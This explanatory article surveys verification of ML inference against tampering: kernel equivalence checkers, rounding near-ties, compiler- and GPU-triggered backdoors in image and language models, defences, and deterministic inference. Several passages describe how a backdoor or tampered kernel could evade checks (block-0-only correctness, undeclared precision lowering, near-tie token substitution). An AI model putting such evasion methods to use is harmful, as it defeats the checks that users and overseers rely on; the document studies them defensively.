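*SMT-Based Translation Validation for Machine Learning Compiler* (Bang, Nam and colleagues, 2022) applies translation validation to MLIR. Its tool, mlir-tv, takes a program before and after a compiler pass and uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the two versions differ. It needs no hints from the compiler.

Solvers are slow at floating-point arithmetic, so mlir-tv leaves most of it undefined. Suppose a compiler replaces a + b with b + a. The tool specifies only that addition gives the same result in either order, plus a few facts about special values such as infinity. The solver then searches for any function with those properties that would make the two programs differ. If none exists, the change is correct however addition rounds. The programs involve at most four distinct numbers (a, b and one result each), so each number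 needs only two bits instead of the usual 32.

This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't cover regrouped sums, which give different bits. To accept them, the tool has to assume further properties of addition. With such assumptions, Bang and colleagues validated high-level compiler passes for two small image classifiers, SqueezeNet and MobileNet, and a text classifier, after splitting the models into parts. They also found places where MLIR's implementation didn't match its specification. When the two differ, someone has to decide which is right before a proof of equivalence is very useful.

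mlir-tv checks passes that run before the compiler generates code for a particular chip, so it doesn't deal with the thousands of threads in a GPU kernel.

### Checking every order in which threads can run

In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) present Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It takes a simple reference kernel and an optimised version, both in PTX, the assembly language that Nvidia's software later turns into machine code.

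A GPU divides a kernel's work among thread blocks, groups of typically 128 to 1,024 threads that share a small, fast memory. Each block usually computes one tile of the output. Threads can run at different speeds, so the result of a badly written kernel can depend on the order in which their operations happen. There are far too many possible orders for a checker to try them all.

Volta tries only one. It runs the first thread until it finishes or reaches a barrier, a point where threads wait for one another, then does the same with each remaining thread in turn. The execution is symbolic, so each input is a symbol such as x₀ instead of a number, and each instruction builds a formula. If a thread loads x₀ and x₁ and adds them, it holds the formula x₀ + x₁. At the end, every output is a formula in the inputs.

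Along the way, Volta records which threads read or write each memory location. It reports a race if two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes to it, and no barrier separates the two accesses. It reports a deadlock if all remaining threads are waiting and no barrier can release them. Every race it reports can happen in some real order of execution.

Checking one order of thread steps is enough because of a property called confluence. Suppose two threads are each about to take a step. If they use different memory locations, or both only read, the result is the same whichever goes first. If they use the same location and one writes to it, Volta reports a race. By chaining such steps, Driscoll and colleagues show that all orders give the same formulas unless the kernel has a race or a deadlock, both of which Volta detects. They checked the proof with Agda, a program that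 verifies mathematical proofs.

### Ordinary and online softmax

The researchers illustrate Volta with softmax, a step in the attention mechanism of language models that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. For four inputs, the weights are

yᵢ = e^xᵢ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃)

In the ordinary kernel, each of four threads writes one exponential to shared memory and waits at a barrier. Each thread then adds up all four and divides its own by the total. Without the barrier, thread 0 might read thread 1's exponential before thread 1 had written it, and Volta would report a race.

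Online softmax, which the fast attention kernel FlashAttention uses, avoids storing the exponentials. It goes through the inputs once, keeping the largest value so far, m, and a running total, d. For each new input v, it updates both:

m′ = max(m, v)

d′ = d·e^(m − m′) + e^(v − m′)

Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the largest values after two, three and four inputs. Symbolic execution gives the final total as

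D = ((e^(x₀ − M₁) + e^(x₁ − M₁))·e^(M₁ − M₂) + e^(x₂ − M₂))·e^(M₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃)

and the outputs as e^(xᵢ − M₃)/D. This looks nothing like the ordinary formula, but multiplying out the brackets cancels M₁ and M₂. The term for x₀, for example, becomes

e^(x₀ − M₁)·e^(M₁ − M₂)·e^(M₂ − M₃) = e^(x₀ − M₃)

The other terms simplify in the same way, so D is the ordinary total multiplied by e^(−M₃). The numerator contains the same factor, which cancels, so the two kernels are equal over the reals.

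Volta needs a method that finds such simplifications reliably. It cross-multiplies the fractions, subtracts one side from the other, and collects the result into a sum

p₁·e^h₁ + p₂·e^h₂ + … + pₘ·e^hₘ

where the p's and h's are polynomials in the inputs and no two exponents are the same. Any constant in an exponent moves into the polynomial in front. Driscoll and colleagues prove that this sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero, so Volta only has to check whether all the coefficients cancel.

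The proof is easiest to follow with one variable, x. As x grows, one of the exponents eventually outgrows all the others. If we divide the whole sum by the exponential with that exponent, every other term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the polynomial that multiplied it. Since the sum is always zero, this polynomial must also shrink towards zero, and only the zero polynomial does. We can then remove that term and repeat the argument for the rest.

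The theorem doesn't cover maximums or nested exponentials. Volta handles these with extra simplification rules, which may fail to recognise that some formulas are equal. In the softmax example, the M's cancel whatever their values, so the proof doesn't depend on their being maximums.

### What Volta has checked

Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on kernels written by people, language models and compilers. The table gives the time per kernel.

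| Kernels compared with a simple reference | Symbolic execution | Deciding equality |
|---|---|---|
| Four ways of adding 128 numbers | under 0.01 s | under 0.001 s |
| Seven matrix multiplications from a tutorial | 30–45 s | 89–94 s |
| Three versions of FlashAttention | 4–8 s | about 154 s |
| A convolution written by a language model | 32 s | 14 s |
| Three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code | 28–40 s | 13 s |
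| Three matrix multiplications from the TileLang compiler | 1–19 s | 3–60 s |

Each check took less than three minutes. The method for exponentials was essential. Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, could verify the kernels that contain no exponentials but none of the three versions of FlashAttention.

Volta rejected three more kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on adding numbers. The kernels relied on threads in a warp staying in step without a barrier, which NVIDIA stopped guaranteeing after the tutorial appeared. Testing on old hardware might never have revealed the problem.

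To keep these checks manageable, Volta accepts only kernels whose tensor sizes, number of threads, memory addresses and branch outcomes are all known in advance. This excludes kernels that choose the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, because their branches depend on the data. It probably also excludes many kernels that read vLLM's attention cache, because they look up the addresses of its scattered pages at runtime. Volta handles barriers but not the asynchronous copies that many recent kernels use, and it doesn't support square roots, which are common in normalisation layers.

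Some of this strictness helps detect tampering. Volta rejects any kernel with a branch that depends on the data, so it would reject one that branches when its input contains a secret pattern.

A more serious limitation is that Volta compares only the first thread block of each kernel and assumes that the others behave alike. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, which usually affect every block, but an attacker could write a kernel that calculates correctly in block 0 and corrupts the results in block 7. To catch this, a verifier would have to check every block. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in 64 by 64 tiles uses 4,096 blocks. At two minutes per block, checking them all would take one processor core nearly six days, although many cores could share the work. Even then, Volta couldn't compare kernels that divide the work among blocks differently, which is a common optimisation.

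### Whole kernels and 82 real bugs

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) removes several of these restrictions. Its tool also executes PTX symbolically over the reals, but it runs every thread block and compares the complete outputs, so it doesn't matter which block computed which number. It can follow a calculation through several kernel launches, and it supports many asynchronous copies and atomic additions, in which several threads safely add to the same memory location.

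Running every block produces many more formulas to compare, so Racer saves time by reusing proofs. In a matrix multiplication, the formulas for two outputs differ only in the row and column they use, so renaming the variables turns a proof for one into a proof for the other. For one kernel with 8,192 outputs, 16 proofs were enough, and Racer finished in 71 seconds. Checking each output separately still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped it after more than ten minutes.

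Racer returns one of three verdicts: equivalent, not equivalent, or unknown. To reject a kernel, it searches for a concrete input on which the kernel's output differs from the reference's. One of the paper's examples is an old bug in vLLM's code for rotary embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. For one family of models, the code paired the wrong numbers. The first output should have been c₀x₀ − s₀x₁, but the kernel computed c₀x₀ − s₀x₂. The difference is s₀(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 when s₀ = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

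Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 sources. It proved 1,698 equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration, with no sign of a bug in any other. It rejected 499, about a fifth, mainly because they used features it doesn't support. Among the rest, the researchers identified 82 bugs in 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were new, and maintainers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of those.

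Several of the bugs would also make good hiding places for an attacker:

- A function in the attorch library should set inputs of exactly 0.5 to zero but leaves them unchanged. Random tests almost never produce exactly 0.5.
- A kernel in Triton-distributed adds its result to a memory cell that nobody has cleared. Its answer is correct only if the cell happens to contain zero.
- A kernel in the flash-linear-attention library correctly fills an output of 64 numbers, then writes another 4,032 beyond the end of it. A test that looks only at the output would pass.
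- A normalisation kernel in FlagGems has to recover a variance v from the stored value 1/√(v + ε). It should subtract the small constant ε at the end but adds it instead. If ε is 0.00001, the variance comes out 0.00002 too high, which is small enough to pass for rounding error.

Vu and Tan estimate that comparing outputs within a tolerance would expose at most 47 of the 82 bugs, even if a tester could try every possible input. NVIDIA's memory-checking tool detected 18, and Volta detected 9. In 41 cases, Volta stopped at an instruction it didn't support. The comparison favours Racer because it includes only bugs that the Racer study found, but it still shows that many production kernels fall outside Volta's restricted class.

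Racer's verdict applies only to the tensor sizes and launch settings it checked. Many kernels take the size as an argument, so an attacker could write one that behaves properly at the size in the proof and differently at another. The verifier should therefore check every configuration the server uses, and the server should refuse to launch the kernel in any other. Racer's references also need scrutiny, because a language model drafted some of them under the researchers' direction. That is fine for finding bugs, because a person reviews each reported difference, but in a tamper check a faulty reference could lead the verifier to approve a faulty kernel.

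### The proofs leave out rounding

Volta and Racer both prove equality only over the real numbers. Driscoll and colleagues expect a checker that modelled rounding exactly to reject many heavily optimised kernels.

The ordinary and online softmax kernels are provably equivalent over the real numbers, but that proof doesn't cover floating-point overflow. Suppose the inputs are 100, 0, 0 and 0. The ordinary kernel computes e¹⁰⁰, which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the result overflows to infinity. The kernel then divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". Online softmax first subtracts the largest input, 100, so it computes e⁰ = 1 and correctly returns a first weight of 1. An attacker could change the online kernel to subtract the smallest input instead. The altered kernel would still be equivalent to the original over the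 reals, but it would overflow on these inputs.

Volta also treats a conversion between floating-point formats as if it changed nothing. It therefore can't distinguish a kernel that keeps its intermediate results in 32 bits from one that converts them to a shorter format and back. A provider who lowered precision this way without declaring it would pass the check. Inspecting the code could help, because PTX instructions name the formats they use. The verifier could list the formats in the new kernel and reject the kernel if it uses any that the approved one doesn't.

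A proven bound on the rounding error would be better, and existing tools can produce such bounds. But according to Driscoll and colleagues, reordered tensor calculations have huge worst-case errors on contrived inputs, so a verifier learns little from the bounds.

### Which translators still have to be trusted

The proofs also stop at PTX, because it is the lowest-level GPU language that Nvidia publicly documents. Nvidia's software then translates PTX into machine code, and a mistake or backdoor in that software could turn a proven kernel into a harmful one. To validate this translation, an outsider would need a reliable description of what each machine instruction does.

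Even if the translator hasn't been tampered with, the server may run machine code that didn't come from the proven PTX. If the PTX is translated ahead of time, an attacker could submit harmless PTX for the proof and install different machine code on the server. It is safest for measured software on the server to translate the approved PTX itself and load only the result. If the translation is repeatable, the verifier could instead redo it and compare hashes. Both methods tie the machine code to the PTX, but they don't show that the translator is correct.

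The compilers that produce PTX, such as Triton and NVIDIA's nvcc, need less trust. If one of them inserts a backdoor into the optimised kernel, the PTX contains it and the equivalence check should fail. The check could miss the backdoor if the same compiler also translates the reference and inserts the same backdoor there. The verifier can guard against this by compiling the reference with an independent compiler or by having someone read the reference's PTX. Reading the PTX is practical for simple references. In Volta's tests, the matrix multiplication reference was 185 lines long and the attention reference was 477.

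A tamper check also has to use the PTX from the server. Vu and Tan compiled the kernels themselves with particular versions of nvcc and Triton, which is enough for finding bugs in the source code, but a server with other versions might run different PTX.

The checker is another piece of software to trust. The Agda proof covers confluence in a simplified language, not Volta's own code or its interpretation of each PTX instruction. Racer relies on Z3, the algebra library SymPy, and templates for recognising functions such as logarithms in compiled code. An attacker could search any of these for an error that makes non-equivalent kernels appear equivalent. Checking a kernel with both tools would make this harder, though any error about what PTX instructions mean would affect both.

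Some kernels can't be checked this way. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, is proprietary, and when a supplier provides a kernel only as machine code, there is no PTX to analyse. The verifier then has to trust that the supplier's kernel computes what it should.

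## Can tampering hide inside accepted rounding differences?

A proof of equality over the real numbers accepts any difference that rounding causes. A verifier can also check that the scores stay within a tolerance τ, but the model's decision depends on which score is highest. When the two highest scores are almost equal, a difference far below any practical tolerance can change the decision, and an attacker who supplies the model can exploit this.

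### When the top two scores nearly tie

Suppose the approved program gives label a the highest score, Mₐ, and label b the second highest, M♭. The gap between them is g = Mₐ − M♭. The running program's scores differ from these by small errors, eₐ and e♭. It chooses b over a when

M♭ + e♭ > Mₐ + eₐ

which is the same as

e♭ − eₐ > g

Only the difference between the two errors matters, so an error that raises both scores equally has no effect.

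Suppose a model that screens requests scores "refuse" at 2.000003 and "allow" at 2.000001. Compilation lowers the first score by 0.0000015 and raises the second by 0.000001. The scores are now 2.0000015 and 2.000002, so the model allows the request. A check with a tolerance of 0.001 still passes, because the tolerance is more than 600 times larger than either error. A smaller tolerance reduces the number of inputs on which this can happen, but with any tolerance above zero, it can still happen on inputs where the two scores differ by less than twice the tolerance.

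### How often language models come close to a tie

A language model makes a decision like this for every token. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) measured the gap at 18,689 positions in a model's output. The median was 3.12, which makes the best token about 23 times as probable as the second-best. At 8.1 per cent of positions, the gap was 0.25 or less, so the best token was at most 1.28 times as probable.

The study compared ordinary decoding with speculative decoding, in which the model checks several proposed tokens at once. Of the 296 places where the outputs first diverged, 295 had a gap of 0.25 or less, and 39 per cent of them were exact ties. Exact ties are possible because the 16-bit format BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, for example, it can represent only numbers that are 0.125 apart.

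Changing the GPU has a similar effect. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found a median gap of 0.125 at the first token on which two GPU types disagreed in BF16. It estimates the probability p that a given token flips as half the probability that the gap is smaller than the hardware's shift, since a shift in the other direction would only widen the gap. An answer of L tokens then diverges somewhere with probability

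1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If rounding differences have a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each token, a 500-token answer diverges 39 per cent of the time, so a verifier can't treat every changed token as tampering.

Measuring the size of the rounding error doesn't help much either. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model on 100 maths problems in two 16-bit formats, and 59 of the answers differed. The errors inside the model were about as large whether or not the answers agreed. The gap did differ, with a median of about 0.00001 where answers diverged and 5.9 at comparable points in the answers that agreed.

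An attacker who controls the sampler can also exploit near ties without changing the model. If the gap between the top two tokens is 0.25 or less at 8.1 per cent of positions, a 500-token answer has about 40 places where the attacker could choose the second token and make it look like a rounding difference. Doing this often would cause more mismatches than honest servers produce, so the verifier should count near-tie mismatches instead of excusing each one.

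### Models that change when compiled or moved

An attacker who supplies the model can manipulate it beforehand instead of waiting for ties. Chen and colleagues tested manipulated versions of six image classifiers with three unmodified compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of an image. Before compilation, the patch produced the attacker's label about as often as random guessing would. After compilation, it did so for between 96.6 and 100 per cent of images, depending on the combination of model, compiler and hardware. In manipulated versions of two small text models, BERT and RoBERTa, the triggers worked 99 per cent of the time after compilation.

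The attacker can restrict the effect to one combination of compiler and hardware. One manipulated model gave the attacker's label 99.8 per cent of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. In the other five combinations the rate was 10.8 per cent, close to chance for a task with ten labels.

Moller and colleagues used the GPU itself as the trigger. Their manipulated models classify a chosen image correctly on one Nvidia GPU and wrongly on another, with no patch in the image. They tried this on three image classifiers and five GPU configurations, with 100 attempts for each pair of configurations. Average success rates were at least 94 per cent, except for one pair on the ResNet classifier. That pair was an A100 and the same chip partitioned for sharing, which produced identical bits and so left no rounding difference to exploit. Partitioning the chip did change the rounding on the other two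 classifiers.

The researchers could also make a model fail on one GPU configuration and stay correct on all the others, with success rates between 64 and 99 per cent. The success rate stayed above 50 per cent when the attack targeted up to four chosen images at once, but fell too low to be useful with more.

Compiling a model can change the label it gives some inputs, even if nobody has tampered with it. Chen and colleagues took 100 of the most popular image models on Hugging Face and searched for images on which the top two labels nearly tied. For 31 of the models, they found patterns that made the compiled model give a different label from the original in at least 80 per cent of trials, even with random values in the rest of the image. The patterns were large and came from a deliberate search, so ordinary users are unlikely to send one by accident.

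### Tests on large language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger is a fixed word in the prompt that is meant to work only when the server runs the model in an optimised form.

With PyTorch's compiler, triggered prompts produced the attacker's answer 85.1 per cent of the time on average. Without the compiler, the models gave the harmless answer to about 89 per cent of triggered prompts, so the backdoor was less well hidden than in the image classifiers. The attack's success rate was 95.4 per cent with 8-bit quantisation, which is a deliberate change and not just a rounding difference, and 61.7 per cent with CUDA graphs. Replaying the same kernels should give the same bits, so the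 recorded CUDA graph probably used different kernels.

The researchers also ran the models they had built for PyTorch's compiler on vLLM without adapting them. The average success rate fell to 55.3 per cent and was at least 50 per cent in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the exact serving stack, although knowing it helps.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear from the percentages. Each task had two possible labels and 80 test examples, and was run only once. The researchers compared the labels' scores instead of letting the model write an answer. Some unmodified models already gave the attacker's answer. One Llama model with 1 billion parameters did so for every medical question containing the trigger, whether or not the model was compiled. The experiments show that the effect exists in language models of this size, but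 not how reliably an attacker could control a long answer from a much larger model.

### What random tests miss

If a model misbehaves on a fraction q of inputs, n random tests all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A hundred tests have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a fault only if it affects at least about 3 per cent of inputs.

A small sample can miss rare disagreements between a model and its compiled version. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, compilation changed none of the decisions on 100 random inputs. But they also found that one unmodified classifier disagreed with its compiled version on 0.06 per cent of images in a full test set. At that rate, a random sample of 100 images has a 94 per cent chance of containing no disagreements.

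Testing a larger sample reveals these disagreements but not which models are malicious, because both unmodified and manipulated models almost always agree with their compiled versions on ordinary test images. The agreement rate was at least 99.94 per cent for unmodified models and at least 99.91 per cent for manipulated ones. The formula also holds only if the tests resemble the inputs the attacker targets. Random images almost never contain the attacker's patch, so testing more of them barely improves the odds of detecting the attack.

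Specialised backdoor detectors did no better. Chen and colleagues ran four of them on the uncompiled models, and all four gave scores similar to those of clean models, which is understandable because the trigger had no effect before compilation. Inspecting the compiled model would make more sense, but they note that compiled models often lack high-level information, which may make such tools harder to apply.

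### When every component is genuine

In all three attacks, only the model's weights are malicious. The compiler, kernels, driver and GPU can all be genuine, so attestation succeeds and a log of kernels lists only known ones. An equivalence proof over the real numbers also succeeds, because the compiler's optimisation is legitimate. If someone has approved the manipulated weights, their hash matches too.

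Inspecting a model before compilation therefore doesn't show how it will behave afterwards. Whoever approves a model should test the compiled version on the hardware that will serve it, and treat the result as evidence about that combination only. A new GPU type or compiler update could activate behaviour that never appeared in the tests, even if nobody tampers with the server.

Comparing answers with a reference implementation helps only if the reference runs differently from the server. A reference that used the same compiler and GPU would reproduce the malicious answer, and the check would pass. An uncompiled reference could expose the difference if the verifier checks a request that triggers the malicious answer, but it would also disagree with the server more often because of harmless rounding differences.

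Some attacks are harder to distinguish from rounding than others. In Moller and colleagues' models, the chosen input sits close to a tie between labels, so a changed label looks like a legitimate rounding difference. In Wang and colleagues' models, the small difference grows inside the network until the final scores are far apart. Comparing scores should catch that, even with a generous tolerance, if the comparison includes a triggered prompt.

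### Defences and their costs

The table gives the share of attacks that still worked after each defence. For the GPU attack, the researchers tested only backdoors that had worked to begin with.

| Defence | GPU attack (Möller and colleagues) | Compiler attack on image classifiers (Chen and colleagues) | Compiler attack on language models (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 100% | 85% |
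| Random noise added to the input | Most survive small noise; few survive larger noise | Not reported | 47% |
| A different batch size | From near 0% to near 100% | Not reported | Not reported as a defence |
| A different numerical precision | 10–25% | Not reported as a defence | 77% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 0–6% after one step | 5–24% | 0.6% |

Changing how the model runs is an easy but unreliable defence. Input noise cut the attack's success rate from 92 to 25 per cent on one of Wang and colleagues' models, but only from 79 to 78 per cent on another. Most of their attacks still worked at higher precision, but they were easier to notice. The share of triggered prompts that got a harmless answer from the uncompiled model fell from 89 to 23 per cent, so a tester who knew the trigger would usually see the backdoor before deployment.

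Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, worked best in the two studies that compared several defences. Moller and colleagues removed at least 94 per cent of their backdoors with a single training step on 256 images. Wang and colleagues retrained the later layers on a small trusted data set, which brought the attack success rate to 2 per cent or below in every model. They claim this result for all three of their defences in the abstract, but their detailed figures support it only for fine-tuning.

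Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and had less success with it. After fine-tuning, the trigger still worked on 24, 18 and 5 per cent of images for three classifiers, compared with about 10, 10 and 1 per cent for clean models. They still found between 88 and 126 natural triggers in each fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning takes GPU time and labelled data, and the new weights need a new reference value and another round of testing. A customer of a hosted model can't do it.

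A model's developer could instead train it to avoid near ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, penalised small gaps during training and cut the number of tokens that changed with batch size by 35 per cent. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and the tokens that still changed had the same median gap as before, 0.125. Such training may reduce disagreement between honest runs, but it offers little protection if the developer is the attacker.

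The server can also recheck close decisions as they occur. *MarginGate* (2026) reruns a step with repeatable arithmetic whenever the gap is small. It made whole answers repeatable across batches and rechecked 18.56 per cent of steps for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 15.05 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the gap was below 0.001, Du and colleagues recalculated only the final scores, in 32-bit arithmetic. This added less than 4 per cent to response time and raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU, but gave no benefit with batches of eight or more.

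Both methods address rounding differences that arise without tampering. They might also catch an attack that relies on a near tie in the final scores. They would probably miss Wang and colleagues' backdoors, because by the last step the malicious answer can score far above the others, so nothing triggers a recheck.

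## Can inference be made to give identical bits, and at what cost?

An attacker can pass off tampering as rounding differences only because the outputs of untampered servers also differ from one another. If every untampered run of a request produced the same bits, a verifier could re-run it and treat a single different bit as a departure from the specification. But on ordinary servers, the same prompt can get different answers from the same machine, even with greedy decoding, where the server always picks the highest-scoring token.

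### How batch size changes an answer

A server that received exactly the same requests, grouped in the same way, would return exactly the same answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, argues that differences between runs don't usually come from the GPU's parallelism, which is a common explanation. Some kernels do use an instruction called an atomic add, which lets many threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the order of addition varies from run to run. But a language model normally computes its scores without any atomic adds, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

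In practice the grouping changes all the time, because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects how kernels divide their sums. To multiply two matrices, a kernel cuts the output into tiles and assigns each tile to a GPU core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a GPU with more than a hundred cores. The kernel may then split each sum among several cores and add the partial results, which is called split-K.

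Suppose the sum is 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 + 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. One core adding from left to right loses the first 1 to rounding and gets 1. If two cores add two numbers each, both lose their 1 and the total is 0. A kernel is batch-invariant if it avoids such changes, so a request's result doesn't depend on which or how many other requests the server processes with it.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

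### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

Three operations in a language model involve long sums, so Thinking Machines had to make each of them batch-invariant.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, using the sum of their squares. The simplest batch-invariant kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core. In a large batch, a core handles several tokens in turn, and the order of addition within each sum stays the same. In a small batch, this kernel leaves some cores idle, where an engineer would normally split the sums to use them. Small batches finish quickly anyway, so the idle cores may not matter much.

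For matrix multiplication, the kernel must use the same tiles and the same tensor-core instruction at every batch size, without splitting sums (split-K). Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix, and different instructions may add the products in different orders. With a small batch, a large instruction wastes most of its work. Thinking Machines' kernel was about 20 per cent slower than NVIDIA's library. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a larger gap on one of the matrix shapes in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and NVIDIA's at 527, partly because NVIDIA's uses split-K and newer hardware features.

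Attention is the hardest case because its sums run over all the earlier text. Some kernels process cached tokens separately from new ones. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens need three blocks and 48 new ones need two, making five. The same 128 tokens processed together need only four, so the sums are grouped differently. Thinking Machines solves this by writing the new tokens into the cache first and then processing everything as one sequence.

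A kernel that generates one token at a time also has too little parallel work unless it splits the sum over the cached text into pieces. Ordinary kernels vary the number of pieces with the load. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

In a test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Thinking Machines' first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. The company had not put much effort into optimising the deterministic version.

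### Running fast and checking afterwards

vLLM and SGLang have since added modes based on batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues object that these modes slow down every request in a batch, even if only one of them needs a reproducible answer. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one request needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415.

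Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks them in a second pass with a fixed order of addition. Suppose the confirmed text ends with token A, and the fast kernels generate B, C and D. The checking pass processes A, B, C and D together and computes what should follow each one. If it gets B, C, D and E, the server accepts all four. If it gets B and then X, the server keeps B and X, discards C and D, and continues from X. Each pass confirms at least one new token, so generation always advances.

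The checking pass always processes the same number of tokens, adding dummy tokens if necessary, so its kernels divide their sums the same way each time. It also overwrites the attention cache with its own values. Otherwise, rounding differences from the fast kernels would remain in the cache and could change later tokens, even if every token so far had passed.

Checking more tokens at once is more efficient per token, but the server has to regenerate more of them after a mismatch. In one test, the share of tokens it had to regenerate rose from about 7 per cent when it checked 32 tokens at a time to 46 per cent when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

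Gond and colleagues ran LLM-42 on eight offline workloads in which every request needed a reproducible answer. The server had to recompute 10.97 per cent of tokens on one workload and less than 3 per cent on each of the others. SGLang's deterministic mode lost between 24 and 36 per cent of its throughput on these workloads. LLM-42 was faster than that mode on all but one, where it was 6 per cent slower. In the test where one request out of 11 needed a reproducible answer, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second.

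In the prototype, each check briefly pauses all other requests, and the server can't reuse cached text from earlier turns of a conversation. The speed results cover only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 for reproducibility, but it could also narrow what a verifier has to inspect. The user receives only tokens that the checking pass has confirmed, so an altered fast kernel could slow the service but couldn't change the answer, unless it interfered with the checking pass, for example by writing to its memory. The verifier would still need to check the kernels that process the prompt, the checking pass, and the code that accepts or discards tokens.

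Other systems control the shape of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stronger than necessary and uses scheduling and padding to keep kernels working on fixed sizes. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's shape. In tests with five models on three types of GPU, with batches of up to 16 requests, it exactly reproduced the generated tokens and the 20 highest scores at each step.

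### A definition that covers the whole server

Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in chunks, reuse cached text from another request, or delete part of the cache and compute it again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of deterministic inference that covers all of these.

The definition fixes the model's weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that affects the values. Take any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, which includes any random seed. Let ℓᵢ and yᵢ be the scores and the chosen token at position i in one answer, and ℓ′ᵢ and y′ᵢ those in the other. Inference is deterministic if

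ℓᵢ = ℓ′ᵢ and yᵢ = y′ᵢ

bit for bit, at every position that both answers reach.

The researchers tested vLLM and SGLang against this definition on an Nvidia H200, using two attention kernels, FlashAttention-3 and one written in Triton. Three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every comparison when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but none did when running Gemma3-4B. The table gives the number of exact matches for Gemma.

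| Serving mode | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt in chunks (of 90) | Generated text re-read as a prompt (of 384) | Cached text reused (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
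| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Some of the mismatches arise because Gemma limits certain layers to a window of recent text. Whether FlashAttention-3 applies this window depends on a length limit for the whole batch, and applying it also affects the tile sizes. One long request can therefore change the rounding of a short one in the same batch. The third column matters most to a verifier who saves time by feeding a finished answer back as a prompt, so that the model can score every token in parallel. In most of these modes, that shortcut would raise a false alarm almost every time.

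Vosti, the inference engine that Qin and colleagues built to meet the definition, chooses its kernels and tile sizes at start-up, based only on the model and hardware. It doesn't autotune while serving, and it rejects any configuration outside the verified set. It can still group requests freely, divide prompts into chunks and move cached text around in memory. Before reusing a cached page, it compares the tokens, because two different texts could in principle share the hash it uses to find pages.

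The proof has two parts. The first is about the engine, which is written in Rust, and is checked by Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. It shows that every value in the attention cache equals the value the model would compute from scratch for the same text, and that each step of the engine keeps this true. The scores therefore depend only on the request's own text, whatever else the server is doing.

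The second part covers the Triton kernels. An analyser compares two launches of the same kernel, for example one with a single row of input and one with the same row in a large batch. It pairs the operations that affect that row and proves that they happen in the same order on the same values. In matrix multiplication, both launches start from zero and add the same products in the same order, so their running totals are equal after every step. In attention, the longer launch may also process blocks of later text. The analyser proves that these blocks don't change the row's result at all.

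The engine's proof takes about 65,000 lines, while its code takes 14,000, but a large server can check the proof in under a minute. The proof assumes that the Triton compiler, the GPU and the link between the proof's two parts work correctly. It also assumes that attention values never become infinite or "not a number", and Vosti doesn't check for this while running.

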